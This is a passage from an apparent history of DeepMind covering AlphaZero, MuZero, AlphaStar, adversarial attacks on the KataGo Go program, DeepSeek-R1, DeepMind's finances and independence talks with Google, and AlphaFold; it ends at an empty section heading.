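The team wrote in the abstract of its 2017 preprint that AlphaZero could achieve superhuman performance in "many challenging domains", but changed this to "many challenging games" in *Science* a year later. The later wording fits the evidence. The team used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each, as it had with Atari. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. This was a real advance, because chess programmers had spent decades on rules of thumb that were no use in Go. But all three games have two players, no luck and no hidden information, and their rules can be written down exactly.

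Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputed the claim that these systems start *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that the abilities of any mind or machine depend on four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They also chose a type of network that recognises the same pattern wherever it occurs, and built in the knowledge that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. Marcus argued that DeepMind's older Atari program was closer to a blank slate by this measure, and that the Go program's superior results were evidence for building in the right structure.

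Silver and colleagues had listed nearly all of this themselves, so the argument is mainly about what the list means. One item, the use of rotations and reflections, turned out to matter little, since AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero without it. The tree search is a much stronger example for Marcus, because playing strength fell by 2,000 Elo points without it.

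The need for exact rules limits the method more than anything else on the list. During a search, the program has to calculate exactly what position follows each move, and it does this hundreds of times before every move in millions of games. For Go, a few lines of code do this perfectly with very little computation. Nobody has comparable code for a cell, a national economy or a conversation. Hassabis's third condition for a good problem, plenty of data or an accurate simulator, takes this limit into account.

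### MuZero and AlphaStar

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, described in 2019, replaced the rules in AlphaZero's search with a learned model. MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers and learns to predict how a move changes that list. From the new list it predicts the reward, the value and the likely next moves. It models only what matters for choosing a move, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board or the screen. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero or better, and also mastered Atari games, for which AlphaZero had no rules to search with.

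MuZero could plan without a simulator, which answered part of the objection about simulators. But it still needed one for training, because it learned its model by playing enormous numbers of real games in which software enforced the rules and reported the score.

AlphaStar played StarCraft II, the game that Hassabis had named in Seoul. Players see only part of the map and build an economy and an army at the same time, in real time, with about 10^26 possible actions at each moment. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a return to human examples, with AlphaStar trained on human games as well as on games between programs. In such a game, plain self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who learns to beat rock starts losing to scissors. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs with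 different strategies and counter-strategies.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals in private test games, which DeepMind made public the following month. Critics attributed the wins to its speed at the controls, since a player who can steer every soldier separately in a battle does not need a clever plan. According to Scientific American, professionals make more than 300 actions a minute. An analysis summarised in the forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster* put AlphaStar above 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds at a time, and above 1,500 for fractions of a second. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* judged the critics' explanation mostly correct, but warned that raw counts of actions mislead because they leave out how accurately a player aims the mouse, whether an action belongs to a battle, and how much of the map the player can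 see at once.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar's rate of actions and gave it a camera view like a human player's. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes these conditions as professionally approved. In July 2019 DeepMind entered the new version in online games against European players who had agreed that they might face it. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. This result was less spectacular than the earlier one but much better evidence of strategy. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* noted that the program still could not beat the very best players.

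### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a program that has played millions of games against itself still has weaknesses an opponent can exploit. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which was trained in the style of AlphaZero. They trained an adversary only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict the program's replies, but in the game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

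Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, so that the game ended while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This was partly a technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

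The ring attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attack repeatedly caused misjudgements similar to the one Lee's move 78 had caused once in AlphaGo.

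Human amateurs easily beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a professional almost certain to win.

Self-play did not expose the weakness because a program practises only against opponents that play as it does. If neither copy plays towards large rings, neither learns to judge them. Nobody outside DeepMind could try the attack on AlphaZero, but people used it successfully against several other leading Go programs. Wang and colleagues also cite separate work in which an adversary won 65 per cent of games against a replica of AlphaZero with search.

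KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the old adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against the new version, which now examined 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by several of the same researchers, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary, and most of the new attacks were again rings. Go is an unusually easy setting for a defence, since the rules are fixed and the defenders know what the attack looks like.

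### From board games to reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how to train one. Its experimental version, R1-Zero, resembles AlphaGo Zero in name and in part of its method. DeepSeek trained a language model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. A program compared each mathematical answer with the correct one and ran each piece of code against tests. The model's share of correct answers on an American competition for strong school mathematicians rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent.

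The training rule is closer to the original AlphaGo's self-play stage than to AlphaGo Zero. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more probable and the others less probable. Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are right and score 1 point each, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answers are weighted +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before rescaling. Training reinforces every step in a successful answer, just as AlphaGo's training reinforced every move in a won game.

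DeepSeek also tried tree search, citing AlphaGo and AlphaZero as the inspiration, but could not make it work at scale. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a sentence can continue in vastly more ways, and the researchers struggled to train a value network that could judge an unfinished argument. The model also had no opponent, so its problems did not get harder as it improved, the way they do in self-play. R1-Zero also did not start from scratch, because its underlying model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

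Learning from results that a computer can check was the part of DeepMind's game research that carried over most directly to problems outside games. Tree search has worked better where a computer can also check every step. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, uses a search modelled on AlphaZero's. The proof checker Lean determines which steps are valid, as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal.

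## What the successes gained DeepMind inside Google, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind sold none of its game-playing programs, so it needed Google to keep paying for them. It did very well financially in the years after AlphaGo, which outsiders can track fairly easily because its UK company has to file accounts every year. But the founders also wanted legal independence from Google, and after about six years of talks they failed to get it.

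### Six years of accounts

Staff were DeepMind's main expense. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) put its "staff costs and other related costs" at £44.2 million in 2015 and £104.7 million in 2016, the year of the Seoul match. Business Insider and Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) reported that these costs nearly doubled in 2017 and doubled again in 2018. eFinancialCareers (2019), a jobs site for bankers, cited them as a warning to banks considering hiring AI specialists.

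The figures below for later years come from Thomson's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020), The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020), ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* and, for 2021, DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023). The 2016 loss comes from Becker's Hospital Review's *4 things to know about Google’s AI research costs*. Amounts are in millions of pounds.

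| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss | Staff and related costs | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40.2 | −123.5 | 104.7 | about 400 |
| 2017 | 54.4 | −302.2 | 200 | 500 to 700 |
| 2018 | 102.8 | −470.2 | 398 | unknown |
| 2019 | 265.5 | −476.6 | 468 | about 1,000 |
| 2020 | 826.2 | +43.8 | 473 | over 1,000 |
| 2021 | 1,364.7 | +102.4 | 969.4 | unknown |

Hodson's figure for the 2017 loss is £20 million lower than Bloomberg's, presumably because one is before tax and the other after. ITPro reported the 2020 staff costs as those for 2019.

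The headcounts in the last column are the least reliable figures, because DeepMind's accounts don't include any. DeepMind explained in its 2023 filing that other Alphabet companies employ its staff and charge it for them. The New York Times reported 400 people for 2016. According to Business Insider, Hassabis put the number at about 700 when the 2017 results came out, but Sebastian Mallaby gives 500 for June 2017 in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis.

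### Alphabet as the only customer

DeepMind's fast-growing revenue came from other Alphabet companies. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) found only one sentence about the revenue's source in the 2020 accounts, and it cited a service agreement with "another group undertaking" for research and development.

DeepMind's revenue more than tripled in 2020, and it made its first profit. The filings suggest this happened because the rest of Alphabet began to cover all of DeepMind's costs. DeepMind calculates its fee by adding a margin to its own costs, a method it set out in its 2023 filing. In 2019 it spent £717 million and received £265.5 million, so the rest of Alphabet covered 37 per cent of its costs. In 2020 it spent £780 million and received £826.2 million, or 106 per cent, and in 2021 the share was 109 per cent. The Daily Upside's *Google's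 DeepMind Artificial Intelligence Unit Is No Longer a Money Loser* instead attributed the change to the research starting to find practical uses, and ITPro reported a suggestion of creative accounting.

DeepMind's costs rose by only 9 per cent in 2020, while its revenue jumped to just above costs and was just above them again the next year. That would be a strange coincidence if products had caused the jump. Alphabet most probably switched from paying for part of DeepMind's work to paying for all of it plus a margin, which would give DeepMind a profit whether or not anybody used its research. The results for 2022 fit this explanation, as costs fell by £244 million and revenue fell by £284 million, but DeepMind still made a profit of £61 million.

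Loans covered DeepMind's earlier losses. At the end of 2018 it owed £1.04 billion due within a year, £883 million of it to Alphabet, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. Google waived a £1.1 billion loan in 2019, as Thomson reported when the accounts came out in December 2020. Later accounts record £1,114.8 million as a non-refundable capital contribution from DeepMind's owners.

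The waiver was less generous than it sounds, because DeepMind had already spent the money, mostly on salaries, and could not have repaid it without borrowing from Alphabet again. By cancelling the loan, Google admitted that it had been funding a research laboratory rather than lending to a business. The waiver was not a reward for AlphaFold's most celebrated result, which came later, in November 2020. Alphabet could easily afford it. DeepMind's 2019 loss of $649 million was under 2 per cent of the roughly $34 billion that Alphabet earned that year.

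### Cooling, speech and maps

DeepMind had a team called DeepMind for Google that adapted its research for the parent company, and a few of the results became famous. The best known is a 40 per cent cut in the energy used to cool Google's data centres, though people often quote the figure without mentioning that it applies only to cooling.

Richard Evans of DeepMind and Jim Gao of Google announced a system for recommending data centre cooling settings in July 2016. A data centre has thousands of sensors that record temperatures, power, pump speeds and so on. The team trained neural networks on these records to predict how efficiently the building would run under different cooling settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that would break the operating limits. The team then switched the recommendations on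 and off at a working data centre and compared the results.

The 40 per cent was the reduction in energy used for cooling at that site while the system was on. Most of a data centre's electricity goes to the computers. Engineers measure the rest by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Everything above 1 is overhead, which includes cooling and electrical losses. Evans and Gao reported a 15 per cent reduction in this overhead.

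Google's average PUE at the time was about 1.12, so for every 100 units of electricity that reached the computers, it used another 12 on overhead such as cooling. Cutting that overhead by 15 per cent saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6 per cent of the electricity bill. Google used about 5.7 terawatt-hours in 2015, so the same saving everywhere would have come to roughly 90 gigawatt-hours a year, worth perhaps $5 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. That would have been worthwhile, but DeepMind lost £123.5 million in 2016, so cooling could not have justified the expense. In 2018 DeepMind let a later version adjust the equipment directly, under human supervision, and reported average savings of around 30 per cent.

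WaveNet, a speech generator from September 2016, was probably worth more. Many earlier systems joined fragments of recorded speech, whereas WaveNet generated the sound wave directly, predicting each of the 16,000 numbers in a second of audio from the ones before it. In listening tests, people rated its American English 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for recordings of human speech. The first version was far too slow for a phone. A year later, DeepMind had made it a thousand times faster, able to generate a second of speech in 50 milliseconds, and Google put it into the Google Assistant.

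The Daily Upside also mentions a battery-saving feature in Android and a 50 per cent improvement in arrival times on Google Maps. Like the cooling figure, the Maps figure needs careful reading, because it describes the accuracy of the estimates rather than how soon drivers arrived. Google said that its estimates were already accurate for more than 97 per cent of trips, and that in some cities the new method halved the share of inaccurate ones. A city where 3 per cent of estimates had been wrong would now have 1.5 per cent wrong.

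These products used neural networks, like nearly everything DeepMind made, but none used AlphaGo's combination of self-play and tree search. The projects that made DeepMind famous were mostly separate from the ones that helped Google. This may have been lucky for DeepMind. Digitopoly's *Book review* of Mallaby's biography recalls IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but lost IBM billions when the company tried to turn it into a business. The reviewer complains that Mallaby gives little sense of when DeepMind's discoveries shaped Google's services, and asks what made AlphaGo different from Watson. Part of the answer may be that Google never tried to sell AlphaGo.

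### Whether fame brought recruits

From 2016 to 2019 DeepMind's staff grew about two and a half times and its staff costs four and a half times, so the cost per person rose from roughly £260,000 to £470,000. City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses* estimated average pay at £478,000, but that overstates the average salary because staff costs in the accounts also include travel, office hardware and software. Some researchers did earn more than $1 million a year, according to The Standard.

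The growth in staff costs is weak evidence that AlphaGo attracted talent, because those costs include shares in Alphabet. Staff costs doubled in 2021, when Alphabet's share price rose by about 65 per cent, and fell by 39 per cent in 2022, when the share price fell by about as much. The share price may not explain the whole swing, but if headcount had changed that much, people would have noticed.

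AI researchers were also becoming more expensive everywhere. OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory with nothing comparable to AlphaGo, paid its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever over $1.9 million in 2016. Any company that wanted such people had to pay well, whatever its reputation. DeepMind's high pay may even suggest that reputation alone did not attract them, since DeepMind could otherwise have paid less than its rivals.

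There is little evidence about why individual researchers joined, and the well-documented cases suggest different reasons. In October 2014, more than a year before AlphaGo became public, Google bought two small companies founded by Oxford academics and brought seven researchers into DeepMind, three of them professors who kept part-time posts at the university. Google's money and DeepMind's Atari work were enough to attract them. In July 2017 DeepMind opened its first research office outside Britain, in Edmonton, under three professors from the University of Alberta. One of them, Richard Sutton, is a founder of modern reinforcement learning and had supervised David Silver's doctorate. AlphaGo may have helped, but Sutton's connection with Silver was much older.

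John Jumper is the best example of the strategy working, though an odd one, because the grand challenge that drew him to DeepMind had not yet brought it any publicity. According to the Nobel committee's account, he applied in 2017, soon after finishing his doctorate, because he had heard rumours that DeepMind was secretly working on the structure of proteins. For a scientist in his position, the attraction was a well-funded laboratory that would put a team on his problem for years.

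DeepMind's successes probably helped with recruiting, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. They may not have helped DeepMind keep people, since a famous result also makes its creators more attractive to competitors. In the accounts for 2022, DeepMind's directors mentioned only "intense competition" in general among the risks to the business. The next year's accounts, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), listed the retention of talent as a risk.

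### The talks on independence

The founders had tried to limit Google's power before the sale closed, when the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Hodson reported that the agreement gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built, and one of her sources said that all three founders sat on the board. Two years later, a former employee told Parmy Olson, then a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, that the board had never met. Google and DeepMind never published the membership, so outsiders could not check either account.

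In 2015 Google reorganised itself under Alphabet, which would also own several separate businesses. DeepMind's founders saw an opening and began negotiating for a structure of their own. Most of what the public knows about the talks comes from Olson's May 2021 article, her 2024 book *Supremacy*, and Mallaby's biography.

According to Olson's article, DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 that they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", a legal category that does not exist. In the negotiations, they later proposed a company limited by guarantee, a British structure without shareholders that many charities use. Alphabet would have kept funding the laboratory and had an exclusive licence to its technology, but could not have used the technology for weapons or surveillance.

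Under this plan, Google would have paid as much as before and given up control. It is hard to see what Google would have gained, apart from keeping the founders happy. The founders argued that no single company should control a technology as powerful as AGI. The more one believes AGI is coming, the stronger that argument becomes, but a company also has more reason to keep control of the technology.

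Hassabis and Suleyman also persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards a breakaway from Google, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let DeepMind go, according to the summary of Mallaby's book in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). The pledge would have covered about 16 months of DeepMind's spending at the 2018 rate, or about 13 months at the 2019 rate. Google could have worked this out from DeepMind's accounts, so the pledge was probably a weaker threat than its size suggests.

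Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* records that a new firm, DeepMind Holdings Limited, took control of the main UK company in November 2019. Two of Olson's sources said that DeepMind had set up new companies that year in anticipation of a separation from Google. If they were right, the waiver of DeepMind's £1.1 billion loan from its parent in the same year may have been part of the preparations, since the debt would have made DeepMind hard to spin off, though neither Google nor DeepMind has said so. The separation DeepMind had hoped for did not happen, and from 2020 its whole budget came through a contract with Google.

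Suleyman, who had led much of the effort with Hassabis, moved to Google at the end of 2019. The talks resumed in 2020 and progressed to discussing whether the two sides would still share code. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks had ended. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Olson concludes that business interests constrained both Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman until their technology became a commercial product, according to the summary in Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*. The history of the talks largely supports her on DeepMind's legal position, but her conclusion fits the researchers' daily work less well. Throughout these years, Google let DeepMind spend hundreds of millions of pounds on board games, StarCraft and proteins, which had little prospect of earning income soon.

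### Why AlphaGo was not enough

The separation talks started in 2015, before the public knew about AlphaGo, so the match in Seoul did not prompt them. The match may well have made the founders bolder, since they announced the separation to their staff a year later, and it is easier to raise a billion dollars for a famous laboratory. Neither book, as reviewers and reporters have described it, mentions Google making a concession on control because of AlphaGo.

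AlphaGo gave DeepMind's founders little bargaining power, most obviously because Alphabet owned the company outright. The founders could resign, but they could not take the company, its code or its name with them. Their only real threat was that the staff would leave with them.

The successes also depended on Google's machines. AlphaZero was trained on Google's own chips, which nobody outside the company could rent until 2018. Each new result was public evidence of DeepMind's ability, but it also showed Google how much the laboratory needed it. The Digitopoly reviewer finds it hard to imagine another path for DeepMind, because so few organisations could supply that much money and computing power.

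Finally, the match made DeepMind more valuable to Google, which had bought an obscure start-up and by 2017 owned the most famous AI laboratory in the world. Companies are usually reluctant to give up an asset that has done well. Google might have been more willing to let DeepMind go if AlphaGo had lost in Seoul, but then nobody would have offered DeepMind a billion dollars.

This account relies heavily on DeepMind's side of the story. Digitopoly's reviewer notes that Mallaby describes what Hassabis gained and gave up in much more detail than what Google gained and gave up. Google's reasons for saying no are mostly guesswork.

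### Why Google kept paying

Google was patient with DeepMind's losses, which had reached well over £1 billion by the end of 2019. It cancelled the debt and promised more funding.

One explanation is that Google's founders believed in AGI. Larry Page's part in the purchase and Sergey Brin's trip to Seoul both suggest this. *Book review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography posted on the forum LessWrong, credits the two with a better grasp of AI's future around 2017 than Sundar Pichai, then Google's chief executive. Their belief best explains the purchase and Google's acceptance of the early losses, but it explains the later years less well. If DeepMind had depended on their enthusiasm, its budget should have suffered after they handed Alphabet over to Pichai in December 2019, but its costs rose from £717 million in 2019 to £1,254 million in 2021. Either Pichai had come to share their view or there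 were other reasons to pay.

Fear of losing staff is a plausible explanation for how Google treated DeepMind. About 65 per cent of DeepMind's spending in 2019 went on people, Facebook had tried to buy the laboratory before Google did, and after 2015 OpenAI was recruiting from the same small group of researchers. This fear explains the salaries well but the end of the talks poorly, because a company mainly afraid of a walkout would have given the founders at least some of the autonomy they wanted. Google evidently judged that money and interesting work would keep most of the staff, and for several years it was right. The fear was still reasonable. In August 2026 Jeff Dean and several other Google AI researchers left to found a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

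Product value is the weakest of the three explanations for these years. The revenue figures are not evidence for it, because Alphabet set them by contract. Cooling was worth a few million dollars a year on a generous estimate. WaveNet and Maps may have been worth much more, but Google has published no figures, and it had other large AI teams that could have done similar work.

The sums were also small for Alphabet. DeepMind cost 2 per cent of annual profits, so Google could keep funding it on the chance that its founders were right about AGI, without being very sure of any one of these reasons. Google needed to own the result if DeepMind succeeded, which is probably why it would give Hassabis nearly any budget he asked for but refuse to let him leave with the laboratory.

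## AlphaFold and the protein structure problem, 2016 to 2021

While the founders were negotiating with Google, a DeepMind team was trying to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, which biologists had wanted to do for half a century. In November 2020 the team's AlphaFold 2 system predicted the shapes of roughly two thirds of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. AlphaFold 2 had much wider practical use than AlphaGo, because thousands of laboratories could use the shapes it predicted.

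### Why the shape matters

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell. Each is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds, and a gene sets their order. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds up without help, sometimes within milliseconds, and its final shape largely determines what the protein does. Antibodies are Y-shaped and latch on to viruses, while collagen forms cords that carry tension between bones and ligaments. Researchers who know a protein's shape can often guess its function and look for a drug that fits that shape.

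Measuring a protein's shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. This can take years and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per structure, according to *AlphaFold*, a DeepMind blog post from January 2020.

In his 1972 Nobel speech, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's sequence fully determines its structure. If he was right, a computer could in principle calculate the structure from the sequence, a task called structure prediction. Explaining how a protein folds is a different task. It means finding out which parts of the chain come together first, what forces drive them and why some chains misfold. A program can predict the final shape without explaining any of this. Scientists have long used the phrase "protein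 folding problem" for both tasks, which later made it hard to agree on what AlphaFold had solved.

### CASP and its score

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers often published prediction methods that failed when other people tried them on new proteins. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to stop this. Every two years, laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have just measured, or are about to measure, and have not made public. The organisers send out only the proteins' sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing who made each prediction. The organisers counted 97 research groups and over 67,000 predictions in the 2020 round (Kryshtafovych, Schwede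 and colleagues, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, 2021).

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts the residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their correct positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. For each distance, the computer looks for the largest set of residues that fits within it (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021, *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*). GDT is the average of the four counts, each expressed as a percentage of the protein's residues.

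| Distance | Residues within it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 120 | 60% |
| 2 Å | 160 | 80% |
| 4 Å | 180 | 90% |
| 8 Å | 190 | 95% |

GDT = (60 + 80 + 90 + 95) / 4 = 81.25

A GDT score above about 50 usually means that the predicted chain has the right overall fold. Moult treats a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. A prediction would score exactly 90 if, for example, every residue were within 2 Å of its measured position and 60 per cent were within 1 Å. Nobody expects 100, because the measured structures contain errors too. GDT is calculated from only one atom per residue, so it measures the path of the chain but not the positions of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from it.

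### How well the problem suited DeepMind

Protein structure met Hassabis's three conditions for a good problem, though less neatly than Go did. The space of possible shapes is so vast that, as the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969, trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. The objective is clear, since a prediction can be judged by how close it is to the measured structure.

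DeepMind had little data to train AlphaFold on. About 170,000 measured protein structures were available by 2020, far fewer than the games AlphaGo Zero had generated by playing itself. DeepMind could not compute more structures to train on, because simulating the physics of even a medium-sized protein takes too much computation. Self-play and tree search, the methods that had made the laboratory famous, were therefore of little use.

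The problem's great advantage was that it already had a test, CASP, which the field trusted and DeepMind had no part in running. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (August 2026), Moult says DeepMind chose a problem where it could show cleanly whether it had succeeded, "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves".

DeepMind began developing AlphaFold in 2016, although the same article gives the date as 2018. In a blog post also called *AlphaFold*, Senior, Jumper and Hassabis wrote that they had been working on the system for two years. DeepMind's website now dates the post January 2022, but *DeepMind claims early progress in AI-based predictive protein modelling* (Lomas, 2018) quoted it on 3 December 2018. In November 2020 DeepMind referred to "4 years of effort", which also points to 2016. The 2018 date probably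 comes from confusing the start of the work with AlphaFold's first entry in CASP.

### The first AlphaFold, 2018

The first AlphaFold relied on evolutionary evidence about which residues are close together in a folded protein. Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If residues 30 and 80 touch in the folded chain, a mutation that makes residue 30 bulkier may damage the protein unless residue 80 becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together over millions of years. Researchers line up the versions from many species in rows, called a multiple sequence alignment, and look for columns that change together, because those residues are probably close to each other.

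Earlier programs mostly used this clue to predict whether two residues were in contact. AlphaFold predicted how far apart they were, which gives more information about the shape. For every pair, a neural network assigned a probability to each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 Å. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program turned these probabilities into a score for any proposed structure. In simplified form, each pair adds a penalty of −log(probability). If the network gave 8 Å a probability of 0.5 and 15 Å a probability of 0.01, the penalty for that pair would be 0.7 in a structure that placed the residues 8 Å apart and 4.6 in one that placed them 15 Å apart.

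The program then started from a rough structure and repeatedly adjusted the angles along the chain in whichever direction lowered the total penalty. It did this from many starting points and kept the best result. This fits Hassabis's recipe of learning what is plausible and then searching for the best option, although the search method was simple. The distances accounted for most of the accuracy. Without them, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from about 0.64 to 0.27.

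At CASP13 in 2018, AlphaFold ranked first among 98 groups. Assessors divide large proteins into compact units called domains, and for 43 of these, known structures gave little or no help. AlphaFold accurately predicted 24 of the 43, and the next best method predicted 14. Press coverage, including TOP500's *DeepMind Stops Playing Games, Debuts AI Software for Predicting Protein Structures*, instead reported that AlphaFold had the most accurate structure for 25 of 43 proteins and the second team for only 3. Counting first places exaggerates small leads, because a method that is always slightly behind gets no credit.

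*Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* names two other systems at CASP13, RaptorX-Contact and DMPfold, that also used deep neural networks to predict distances. Within two years, automatic servers, some open to the public, performed about as well as the first AlphaFold. If DeepMind had stopped in 2018, it would have won one round of CASP and advanced the field by perhaps two years.

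### AlphaFold 2, step by step

The team first tried to improve its 2018 system but, Jumper told *Nature*, eventually stopped making progress. It then replaced the system with a single network that predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino-acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the network in detail.

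AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for protein sequences related to its target and aligns them. The team helped build one of these databases from 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from soil and seawater. If the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, contains similar proteins, the program can use a few of them as templates.

The network keeps two tables. The first represents the alignment, with a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The second has an entry for every pair of residues, which holds information about their relative positions. A stack of 48 processing blocks, which the team named the Evoformer, repeatedly updates both tables. Columns that vary together in the alignment change the entries for those pairs, and the pair entries affect which parts of the alignment the network weights most heavily. In the 2018 system, information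 went only from the alignment to the distances.

The Evoformer also uses geometry. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart. Each block therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, and does the same for all other triangles of residues. The design does not enforce the 11 Å limit, but it makes such rules easy for the network to learn.

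Next, the structure module converts the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them in several rounds. For most of this process, the chain can break, which lets the program correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs impossible bonds and overlapping atoms, which hardly changes the accuracy.

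The program then feeds its result back into the network and repeats the whole process three more times, which the team calls recycling. To see what the network was doing, the researchers extracted a structure after each of the 48 blocks in all four passes, 192 in total. The network found the final shape of LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, within the first few blocks. But for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly its full depth.

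Finally, the program estimates its own accuracy. It gives each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, for "predicted local distance difference test". The actual test takes pairs of atoms that are close together in the measured structure, finds the share whose distances the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. The network learned in training to predict this number from its own calculations, so it can score a prediction even when no measured structure exists. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* lists DeepMind's bands: very high from 90, high from 70, low from 50, and very low below that.

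DeepMind checked AlphaFold's confidence estimates on 10,795 protein chains. On the best-fit line, a predicted score of 90 corresponded to a true score of about 88.6. Individual proteins varied a good deal (the correlation was 0.76), but biologists could use the estimates to see which parts of a prediction to distrust. AlphaGo had also given its engineers a confidence figure, which was badly wrong after Lee Sedol's move 78.

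The team trained AlphaFold on structures that the PDB had released by April 2018. It first trained one version of the network, had it predict the structures of about 356,000 sequences with no known structure, and kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of the examples from these predictions and the rest from the PDB. This was the closest AlphaFold came to self-play, because a program learned from its own output. But there were no rules to determine whether a prediction was right, as a game's rules determine who has won, so the measured structures remained essential. Training took about 11 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, by DeepMind's count, a tiny fraction of the number AlphaZero had used.

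### The results of November 2020

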